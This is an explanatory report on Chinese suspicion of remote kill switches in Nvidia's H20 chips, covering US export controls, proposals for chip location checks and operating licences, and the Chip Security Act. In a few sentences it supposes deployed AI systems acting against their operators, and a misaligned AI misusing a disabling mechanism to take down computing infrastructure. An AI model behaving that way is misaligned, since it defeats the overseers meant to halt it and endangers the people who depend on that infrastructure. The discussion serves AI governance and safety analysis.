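# Chinese suspicion of remote kill switches in Nvidia chips and the shift to domestic AI chips

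## The chips, the export controls and what a remote off switch would do

On 31 July 2025 China's internet and data-security regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an artificial-intelligence processor made for Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that outsiders could track the chip and turn it off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips give nobody a remote way to access or control them.

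By then the United States and China had been fighting over such chips for almost three years. The United States was restricting their sale, and China was pursuing domestic substitution, replacing foreign chips with Chinese-designed and, where possible, Chinese-made ones. After the summons, Chinese officials discouraged, blocked and rationed purchases of Nvidia chips, while Chinese makers expanded. The dispute matters beyond trade because no American company could switch off a processor that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made. Fear of a foreign off switch may have hastened the shift to domestic chips, and with it the growth of computing power that governments outside China cannot shut down.

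### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first created to handle 3D visuals in video games, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. Drawing a scene and training a model both require huge numbers of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, sells accelerators under the name Ascend.

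Training means running enormous quantities of text or images through a model and adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, a little at a time. Inference is the later use of the finished model. A US rule of January 2025 singled out models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip related to the H20, performs at its peak 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) gives that figure for the H200's whole family of chips. At that speed, one H200 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand would take about six days, and in practice several times that, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

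Companies do build on this scale. In June 2025, the Colossus data center of Elon Musk's xAI held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to Khan and colleagues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) estimates that the computing power for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018.

Total processing performance and memory bandwidth describe an accelerator well enough for most of the policy debate. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value the chip handles. Epoch AI defines memory bandwidth as the fastest rate at which data can move between the chip's memory and its computing units. Accelerators get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. China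 struggles to make HBM in volume. Training needs both measures to be high, while bandwidth often matters more for inference.

The table compares the H20 with the H200 and the B200, which belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's. Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025) gives the processing figures for the H20 and H200. The H200's memory figures come from Nvidia, and the H20's are the widely published ones. The B200's figures come from SemiAnalysis' *B300 vs B200*, and its processing figure is the 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second listed there, multiplied by eight.

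| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,840 | about 36,000 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| US position on sales to China | licence required since April 2025 | licences for approved buyers, agreed in December 2025 | barred |

The H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20 but only 1.2 times its bandwidth. (Published comparisons usually give the performance ratio as "almost six" or "over six", but dividing the two chips' figures gives 6.7.) The H20 is therefore poor for training large models but rather good for running them. This imbalance in its design is a direct result of the export rules.

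### The American controls, October 2022 to July 2025

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the ban was meant to make it harder for China to develop or run AI models at scale.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia designed around the limit. The company first made the A800 and H800, versions of the banned A100 and H100 with a slower link for exchanging results between chips. The A800's link ran at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600 in the A100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS changed the test to count total processing performance and performance density, which relates performance to the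 area of the chip, and this restricted the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia announced the H20 the next month. Lennart Heim, an analyst of AI hardware, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Nvidia kept the H20 under the limits and pushed memory bandwidth, which the rules did not restrict, as high as it could.

BIS tightened the controls again in December 2024, when it restricted HBM itself for all of China and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organizations to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive listed goods. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant in part to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through third countries. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May. This left a large gap, because US export controls restrict where a chip goes, and a customer in Shenzhen can still rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

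In April 2025, Washington told Nvidia that exporting the H20 would require a government licence "for the indefinite future". Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The same month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration privately told chip companies that it would also restrict any chip with a memory bandwidth above 1.1 terabytes a second. As of December 2025, it still had not added that limit to the published regulations.

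In July Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales because the US government had pledged to lift its restriction. BIS approved the sales in August, on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. (The Congressional Research Service dates the approval to August in its text but to July, the month of the pledge, in a table.) The reversal came amid wider bargaining with China. BIS also dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software that July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that the CAC's summons came about two weeks after the H20 reversal and only days after trade talks in Stockholm. The timing gives some reason to suspect that more than chip security was at stake, but it is not conclusive.

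### How Chinese officials steer purchases

The CAC, which oversees online content and the security of networks and data, cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as grounds for the summons. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives the Chinese word for such a summons as 约谈 (*yuetan*), which means roughly "a talk by appointment". The regulator calls a company in, raises its concerns and asks for documents. A summons does not find the company guilty or forbid anyone to buy its goods.

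Officials can also discourage buying through purchase guidance, which means instructions to companies about which chips to buy or avoid. They often give it without publishing a text. Brookings writes that Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy H20s, citing security concerns. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, says the CAC "effectively" blacklisted a later Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Words like "ban", "blacklist" and "discourage" in accounts of the dispute are therefore often a reporter's or analyst's best description of something said in a meeting. They can overstate how firm an instruction was or miss exceptions to it.

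### Finding a chip, reading its data and stopping it

Locating a chip, reading the data on it and stopping it from working are three different abilities, though the argument about the H20 often treats them as one. Each needs a different mechanism and would worry a different person in a Chinese data center.

Location verification means checking where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The reply can be trusted only if it comes with attestation, a cryptographic proof from the chip of its identity and of the firmware it runs. Firmware is the low-level software, signed by the maker, that starts and manages a chip. American legislators wanted location verification in order to catch smuggling. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have the Commerce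 Department require location checks on export-controlled AI chips, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) noted in its report on the summons. A timing check does not require access to the customer's models or files, and it does not stop the chip from working.

Reading the data would take a more intrusive mechanism, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden way to reach or control a device without the owner's permission. An intruder could use one to copy a company's models or its customers' records. The intruder would still have to send the copies out over a network, so an operator can reduce the risk by isolating its machines and monitoring what they send.

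A kill switch, or remote off switch, lets someone other than the owner stop or sharply limit a chip already in use. It could be a hidden command, which isolating the machines would also help against. Another form is an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission that the chip needs to keep working. Isolation would not help against a licence, because the chip would stop by itself once the maker stopped sending renewals. The maker would not need to know where the chip was or what was on it.

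A tracking feature could also become an off switch for any chip in the wrong country if firmware refused to run after a failed location check. This helps explain the Chinese worry about location bills, since the tracking part of such a mechanism would already be in place. But making the chip shut down is a separate engineering decision, so evidence that Nvidia can locate a chip does not show that it can stop one.

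Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* distinguishes acceptable features from unacceptable ones by who controls them. It accepts optional software that works with the customer's knowledge and consent, such as tools for diagnostics and performance monitoring, but rejects any control hardwired into the chip. It compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software for data-center chips that can also indicate where they are, is acceptable by this standard because customers install it themselves. The post is a company's statement about its own products, and it includes no test results and no way for a distrustful buyer to check its claims.

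### Supply leverage and shutdown leverage

Foreign governments can have two sorts of power over a country's AI computing. One is supply leverage, the power to refuse future chips, tools, parts or services. The American export controls are the obvious example. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Washington first blocked advanced chips, then the software and machinery for making them, and finally the components China would need to build that machinery itself.

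Withholding chips puts pressure on a country slowly, because refusing an export licence blocks a sale but does not affect chips that have already arrived. Buyers who expect a restriction can stockpile, and Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 oblige Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of GPUs. Khan and colleagues estimate that recent generations of accelerators have stayed in use for training leading models for roughly four years. A country that loses its supplier can keep using the chips it has, though it falls behind as computing power grows elsewhere.

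Shutdown leverage is the power to stop chips that are already installed. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose every accelerator in a Beijing data center needed a new operating licence from Nvidia each month. The US government could then make the data center useless for AI within a month, without sending anyone there, by ordering Nvidia to stop issuing licences.

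People concerned with AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from advanced AI systems, care about a remote off switch because it could help bring about an emergency halt. This is a rapid, coordinated stop to large training runs or deployments that have become dangerous. It might be needed if a model showed an alarming ability halfway through training, or if copies of a deployed system began to act against their operators. A halt would have to stop chips that are already running, whereas refusing to ship more chips would take effect months or years too late.

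Halting the chips does not always require a remote switch. A data center's operator can end a training run or cut the power, and the Chinese government can order a Chinese operator to do so. A remote switch adds something only when the operator and its government cannot or will not act. Buyers would object to it because a switch that can override an unwilling owner in an emergency can also do so in a trade war, and the owner has no say in how it is used.

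Nvidia also objects on safety grounds. It argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and it cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It adds that its GPUs are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. This last objection is weaker if the switch is limited to data-center accelerators, which would be enough to halt large training runs. The worry about hackers is harder to answer, because anyone who stole the signing keys for operating licenses could threaten every chip that depended on them.

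Another difficulty is that a switch in Nvidia's chips would reach only those chips, so the United States would lose shutdown leverage as Chinese companies moved to domestic ones. If a Chinese company moved a dangerous training run to a cluster of Huawei accelerators, an American order to Nvidia would not stop it. Washington would still have some leverage over Huawei's supply of HBM and manufacturing tools, which Chinese chipmakers find hard to replace. Restricting that supply would limit how many accelerators Huawei could build next year, but it would not stop any already running.

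## Before mid-2025: Chinese distrust of foreign hardware and American designs for controllable chips

By the time the CAC summoned Nvidia, Chinese officials had spent more than ten years treating foreign hardware as a possible tool of foreign governments. For eighteen months, American researchers had also been publishing designs for chips that a regulator could locate or stop. Both affected how plausible the accusation looked in Beijing.

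### The Chinese record, 2013 to 2024

The best evidence for Chinese suspicion came from internal documents of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. That December, Der Spiegel published a catalogue of NSA implants, including some for equipment made by the American companies Cisco and Juniper. In March 2014, Der Spiegel and The New York Times reported that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Two months later, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a document describing how NSA staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, put implants in them and sent them on to the buyers. The documents show tampering after the equipment left the factory, but not that Cisco built in a backdoor. Cisco protested to President Obama about the interceptions.

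Beijing responded through procurement. In May 2014 it announced security vetting for technology in important systems. Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, Reuters found in February 2015. In December 2023 a state testing body published a list of 18 "safe and reliable" processors for official use. All were Chinese, and Intel and AMD were absent. Neither list came with technical findings against the missing companies, so it is hard to tell whether the motive was security or replacing foreign products with Chinese ones.

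Micron, the American memory chip maker, is the closest precedent for Nvidia. The CAC began reviewing its products in March 2023 and announced in May that they had "relatively serious" security problems. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as the systems behind finance, energy and transport, had to stop buying them. The regulator did not identify any flaws or products, or publish any test results. The ruling came seven months after the first American controls on AI chips, and many observers saw it as retaliation.

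In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body with ties to the CAC, made more specific accusations against Intel and called for a review of its products. It cited known processor vulnerabilities, crashes in recent desktop chips and the Management Engine, a small separate computer inside Intel processors that runs firmware signed by Intel. The association alleged that the engine was an NSA backdoor. Independent researchers had documented the vulnerabilities, as well as a hidden setting, made for an American government programme, that turns most of the engine off. But the association published no evidence that the NSA had ever used the engine to break into a computer, and the CAC did not publicly open a review.

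Washington had treated Huawei in much the same way. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee advised American companies to avoid Huawei's network equipment, and it kept part of its case in a classified annex. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying the equipment. American officials told journalists in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks through access points meant for the police, but they did not publish their evidence. Britain, which had a centre for inspecting Huawei's code, published a report in 2019 that described serious defects, but British security officials did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. Washington and Beijing both acted mostly on what a rival government might make a supplier do, and seldom showed that the rival had done it.

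### Who proposed controllable chips, and who warned about them

These cases were about spying and unreliable products. The idea of an AI chip that would stop working without a regulator's permission came mostly from American and British researchers, who proposed it publicly as a way to enforce export controls and improve AI safety.

The fullest early proposal was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They wanted every high-performance data-center AI chip to have a hardened security module. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. Fist also saw a use in AI safety, telling Wired that developers might be able to deploy a model only after it had scored above some threshold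 in a safety test (Knight 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*).

CNAS offered the module partly as a remedy for the damage done by export controls. Broad bans cost American firms sales and risked the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains, whereas a chip with a licence could be sold to a less trusted customer and would stop working if the customer broke the terms. The Commerce Department could encourage companies to build such chips by promising easier access to export markets, for instance by relaxing its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS saw no need for secret monitoring or "back doors", and said officials could leave the features unused at first and turn to them quickly if a new threat emerged. This is sensible planning for an American official, but a Chinese buyer would see a dormant power to stop chips it had paid for, which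 would remain even if officials promised not to use it.

A month later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argued that governments can control computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms, because hardware is physical and countable and a few companies make it. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. The paper gave remote enforcement as one example of how governments could use this control. A small co-processor on the chip would hold a signed certificate, which a regulator would renew periodically with the chip's maker handling the administration. If the certificate expired, the chip would stop or slow down. The paper called such enforcement "highly speculative", and its authors disagreed about which of its ideas were desirable.

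Sastry and colleagues also warned most plainly about a disabling mechanism, writing that it could create serious security and privacy risks and invite abuses of power. Malicious people or a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could use it to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or even endangering human life. They thought the mechanism might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high and fast enforcement was especially valuable. They wanted to confine hardware controls to data-center AI chips, which they estimated made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

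In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues argued that restricting China's access to AI chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement, and that a separate supply chain would in time weaken anyone's ability to govern AI through hardware. They were writing about export bans, but the argument also applies to off switches, since a buyer who fears one has a reason to change suppliers even while sales are legal.

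In April 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) set out an engineering plan for a version of the operating licence, called offline licensing, that Nvidia or another maker might deliver as a firmware update. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment perhaps a year. A regulator could make an emergency halt by withholding licences if somebody discovered very dangerous abilities in an AI system. Petrie's main protection against misuse is control over the signing keys. He would keep licensing decisions away from chipmakers, who have a commercial interest in them, and he suggested that several regulators might have to sign each licence. A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), more bluntly calls an earlier design of this kind a "firmware-based off-switch".

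In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which urged governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They wrote that a chip could deactivate itself if it entered an unauthorised area or failed to renew its authorisation, and compared this to the feature that deactivates a lost or stolen iPhone. The comparison suits a smuggled chip, but a foreign authority would trigger the chip's lock, whereas a phone's lock is normally triggered by its owner.

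Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were mainly concerned with terrorists and other rogue actors, though their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore illegally rerouting a shipment to China. They hoped that China would come to guard its own AI chips in a similar way, as the Soviet Union had cooperated with the United States on nuclear materials. The limitations they list for firmware controls concern imperfect security and do not include misuse of the power to deactivate chips.

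By May 2025 specialists in hardware security had joined in. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on an August 2024 workshop with machine-learning and policy researchers. They suggested that reliable location checks could allow sales to third countries to continue, because the checks would offer a way to find diverted chips and "deactivating them in export-controlled countries" would then be possible. They wrote that access to large-scale AI computing should depend on rules "agreed by democratic nations", which China would presumably have to follow without helping to write. They also warned that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance, and asked for limits on what outsiders could learn about the work a chip was doing.

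None of these proposals had the force of law, and none claimed that Nvidia had already built an off switch. But Chinese officials who read them would have learned that well-connected people in the United States wanted one and thought a basic version was feasible within about a year.

### Device keys and signed firmware

Attestation and location checks depend on a private key, a secret number that the maker puts in each chip at the factory, in memory that outsiders should be unable to read. The maker also records the matching public key, which lets anyone who has it check digital signatures made with the private key. To identify a chip, a server sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number and returns the signature, which the server checks with the recorded public key. A correct signature shows that this particular chip is answering now.

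Attestation adds a report on the chip's condition. As the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and later signs that fingerprint together with the server's random number. Companies already rely on this for ordinary security. According to CNAS, Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. A hospital that rents an accelerator could check the chip the same way before sending it patient records.

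Nvidia signs each version of its firmware with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key. When the chip starts, a procedure called secure boot checks the signature and prevents altered firmware from running. Rollback protection prevents the chip from returning to old versions with known flaws, using a counter that can only go up to record the oldest version the chip may run.

Both features protect customers against intruders, but they also leave Nvidia in sole control of which firmware can run. Nvidia does not publish the firmware's source code, so a Chinese operator can't search it for a hidden command or write a substitute. This is the firmest technical basis for the suspicion about the H20. A new function might need no extra hardware, only a signature from Nvidia, which is subject to American law.

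### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Attestation can be used to check a chip's location if the chip's reply is timed. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends timing over satellite positioning, which needs a clear signal that may not reach chips inside a data center. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

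Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. That is 200 kilometres per millisecond. If *R* is the time for the round trip in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance *D* in kilometres is

*D* = 200 × *R* / 2

Suppose the reply arrives 8 milliseconds after the challenge was sent. That allows 4 milliseconds each way, so at 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip is within about 800 kilometres of the landmark. A more cautious calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, and gives 1,200 kilometres.

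The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because the chip needs time to compute its signature, network equipment adds delays, and cables seldom run straight. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that might go through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travel 11,050 kilometres, though the two cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so a chip in the next building could also take 8 milliseconds to reply. The reply time also doesn't show direction, so after one measurement the chip could be anywhere within a disc around the landmark.

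Locating a chip to within a disc can be enough for export control, even though it does not tell an inspector which building to visit. If the landmark is in Singapore, a reply within 8 milliseconds means that the chip is within 800 kilometres, an area that includes Malaysia and part of Indonesia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there or on the mainland beyond it.

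The inspector learns much less from a slow reply. If congestion stretches the round trip to 30 milliseconds, the disc has a radius of 3,000 kilometres, which includes Guangzhou and Hong Kong as well as Singapore. The test then can't rule out China, but it doesn't show that the chip is there either. After trying the method on real network timings, IAPS expected that under the vacuum-speed calculation, chips in permitted places would often reply too slowly to prove they were there, perhaps more than half the time.

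Using several landmarks narrows the chip's possible location to the area where all the discs overlap. Correcting for the usual delays on each route shrinks that area further. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation and on how many landmarks are nearby. The expense is small for a company of Nvidia's size. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. It also reports that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100.

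IAPS calls the lock that could follow a failed check "region locking" and compares it to printers that reject cartridges from another region. A congested cable could make a chip fail the check even when it is in the right country. That would be a nuisance if the failure only prompted a phone call to the owner, but a lock could shut down a lawful customer's data center.

### A licence that expires

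The operating licence in Petrie's design is a small file. It contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The process then runs as follows:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
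2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is a reasonable one and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and performs no computations.
4. If one passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

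Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At two billion cycles a second, about the top speed of an H100, a chip would use it up in 500,000 seconds, a little under six days. If a regulator stopped issuing licences, how soon the chip halted would depend on their size and how many had been issued in advance. Short licences would stop the chip sooner, but a fault or strike at the licensing office could then shut down even a compliant customer's chips within days.

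The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the regulator. An operator with isolated machines could collect the chips' identity numbers, apply by email and load the licences by hand. Petrie thought owners would prefer this to a system that gave regulators remote access to their chips. It requires no open channel into the data center, but owners would still need a foreign regulator's permission to use their chips.

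O'Gara and colleagues describe the same mechanism in more general terms, as a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The meter might count energy, multiplications or data moving to memory instead of clock cycles, and an expired licence might slow the chip down instead of stopping it. They cite a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie thought that licensing would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. The mining limit shows that Nvidia can restrict what customers do with a chip, but it was an advertised feature of new cards and did not depend on anyone's continuing permission.

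### What Nvidia's chips had and what they lacked

Public documents show that Nvidia's data-center chips have several of the necessary parts. The H100 is the best documented. The H20 is from the same Hopper generation, so it probably has most of these parts too.

| Part | Documented in the H100 or in modern GPUs | Still needed for a remote stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation, in an Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes | New firmware with a licence check, signed by Nvidia and installed on the chip |
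| Identity and attestation | A unique cryptographic identity with which the chip can authenticate itself, according to Avellar and Grunewald | For stricter schemes, signed reports on licence use |
| Protected memory | Enough to record the oldest permitted firmware version, as Petrie infers | Room to record used licences, or a new request at each start |
| Usage meters | Many of the relevant quantities, according to O'Gara and colleagues | A tamper-resistant meter tied to the licence |
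| Halting function | No licence-based halt documented | Code that stops or slows the chip when the allowance runs out |
| Licensing authority | None | A regulator or company to issue licences, with a record of chips and owners |

O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 also has dedicated hardware for encrypting traffic between the chip and its host computer. This hardware supports confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data private even from the operator of the machine. A simple licence would not require it, but it shows that chipmakers build such security features because customers ask for them.

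Petrie concluded that the H100 appears to have all the most important hardware features for his design, but he was working from a short passage in a product brief and could not tell how much protected memory was free. CNAS was more cautious. It thought that current AI chips had some but not all parts of its proposed architecture, and that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of work to make the hardware adequately secure.

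The two estimates differ mainly because the designs have to withstand different levels of attack. A basic licence for cooperative owners requires only modest software. A licence that keeps working when a determined government holds the chip is much harder to build, and CNAS warned that makers do not typically design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The Chinese state would be such an attacker, so even if Nvidia had added a licence to the H20, Washington could not have been sure of stopping the chips that mattered most to it.

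Chips already in China pose another problem because their owners would have to install the new firmware. Petrie expected regulators to need either a legal requirement or an incentive, such as making future purchases or the warranty conditional on the update. Nvidia could load the firmware onto new chips at the factory. On this evidence, Washington could perhaps have had a basic licensing scheme running on newly exported chips within a year or two if Nvidia had cooperated. The published documents contain no sign that such a scheme existed in July 2025, but they cannot rule out a secret function. Testing for one would require an independent examination of the chips and their firmware.

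### The Chip Security Act as introduced

The location proposals reached Congress on 8 May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025). His office's announcement, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, presented it as a measure against smuggling to "adversaries like Communist China". Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later with seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats.

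Location verification was the only technical feature that the Senate bill made compulsory from the start. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require it on covered chips before anyone exported them, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. The bill allowed any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Holders of export licences would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department could check and record where exported chips were and who owned them.

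The bill identified the products it covered by export classification, mainly the categories that contain the American performance limits for AI chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below those limits, and the US government had restricted it separately in April. The bill as introduced therefore probably would not have applied to the H20.

The bill called for study before requiring anything beyond location verification. Within a year of enactment, Commerce and the Defense Department would assess whether chips should have additional mechanisms. (Huizenga's draft left out the Defense Department but kept the other main provisions.) Officials would examine ways to prevent tampering and to verify what work a chip was doing, as well as "methods to modify the functionality" of covered chips "that have been illicitly acquired". For each method they would estimate the cost, the effect on performance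 and the risk of introducing new vulnerabilities, the danger Sastry and colleagues had stressed.

If the Secretary concluded from the study that an additional mechanism was appropriate, the bill would have required the department to mandate it on exported chips within two years of completing the study, without another vote in Congress. The mechanism could have become compulsory about three years after the bill became law.

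The bill does not contain the term "kill switch" or require anyone to disable a chip. Forms of the word "disable" appear only in references to outside interference that officials were to prevent, report or assess. The phrase about modifying functionality comes closest to describing an off switch. It could mean slowing a chip, limiting its connections to other chips or stopping it altogether, but the bill does not specify which. The phrase covers only illicitly acquired chips, so it would not apply to accelerators that Nvidia had lawfully sold to a Chinese company.

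Other passages were looser, letting officials study any other method that the Secretary thought appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" and recommend mechanisms to serve whatever American security or foreign-policy aims the Secretary judged suitable. A suspicious reader in Beijing could take this as allowing an off switch, and supporters later tried to rule that reading out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause, absent from the bill that Chinese officials could read in July 2025, that the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". As Avellar and Grunewald report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act unanimously in March 2026, by which time the dispute over the H20 was eight months old.

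## July and August 2025: the summons over the H20 and Nvidia's reply

### What the CAC wrote

The CAC explained its summons of 31 July 2025 in a four-sentence public statement, which Geopolitechs translated in full. The regulator first said that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light, but it did not describe the problems, name the affected chips or say who had found them. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, softened the claim for foreign readers, saying the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks".

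The CAC then cited American lawmakers who wanted to require a "tracking and location" function in advanced chips for export (必须配备, "must be equipped with"; the Chinese wording appears in part in Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, 2025). The CAC was right about this, but the lawmakers' proposal is weak evidence against the H20. Congress would have had little reason to consider requiring exported chips to report their locations to Washington if they had already been doing so.

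The CAC's most serious claim was that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The regulator did not name the experts or cite a publication. "Mature" could mean that the technologies were ready to be built into products or that they already had been, and the CAC's sentence did not mention the H20.

Many readers saw a stronger accusation than this. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) attributed to the CAC a claim that the technologies were "built into the chip". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), by the American security researcher Bruce Schneier, repeated a similar claim without adding evidence. It quoted a news report that the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

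Finally, to protect the network and data security of Chinese users, the CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials. The regulator connected a risk to the H20 only in this request for an explanation. It gave no deadline and did not specify what evidence would satisfy it.

The CAC cited three laws as its authority but no particular articles. Geopolitechs says the likely ones are Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, Article 44 of the Data Security Law and Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Each allows officials to summon a company when they discover significant risks. The first and third cover companies that run networks or handle personal data, whereas Nvidia sells hardware to such companies. Another article of the Cybersecurity Law covers suppliers that refuse to fix defects in their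 products, but its maximum fine is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is small compared with the $17 billion Nvidia had earned in China in its previous financial year.

The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review, the procedure the CAC had used against Micron. The CAC had not opened one against Nvidia when it issued the summons.

Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had warned on the messaging app WeChat that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use special signals to control devices. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems. In the week before the summons, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" in advanced chips. The word "existing" probably added to the suspicion in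 Beijing.

People close to the CAC told Chen that the regulator was worried the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia chips remotely, and that it wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chip firms. If so, the CAC could have issued the summons without having found anything in the H20.

### Where the claim of "mature" technology came from

The most likely source is an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published in early May, Foster said that the technology for tracking chips after a sale was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, also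 told Reuters that the technology already existed.

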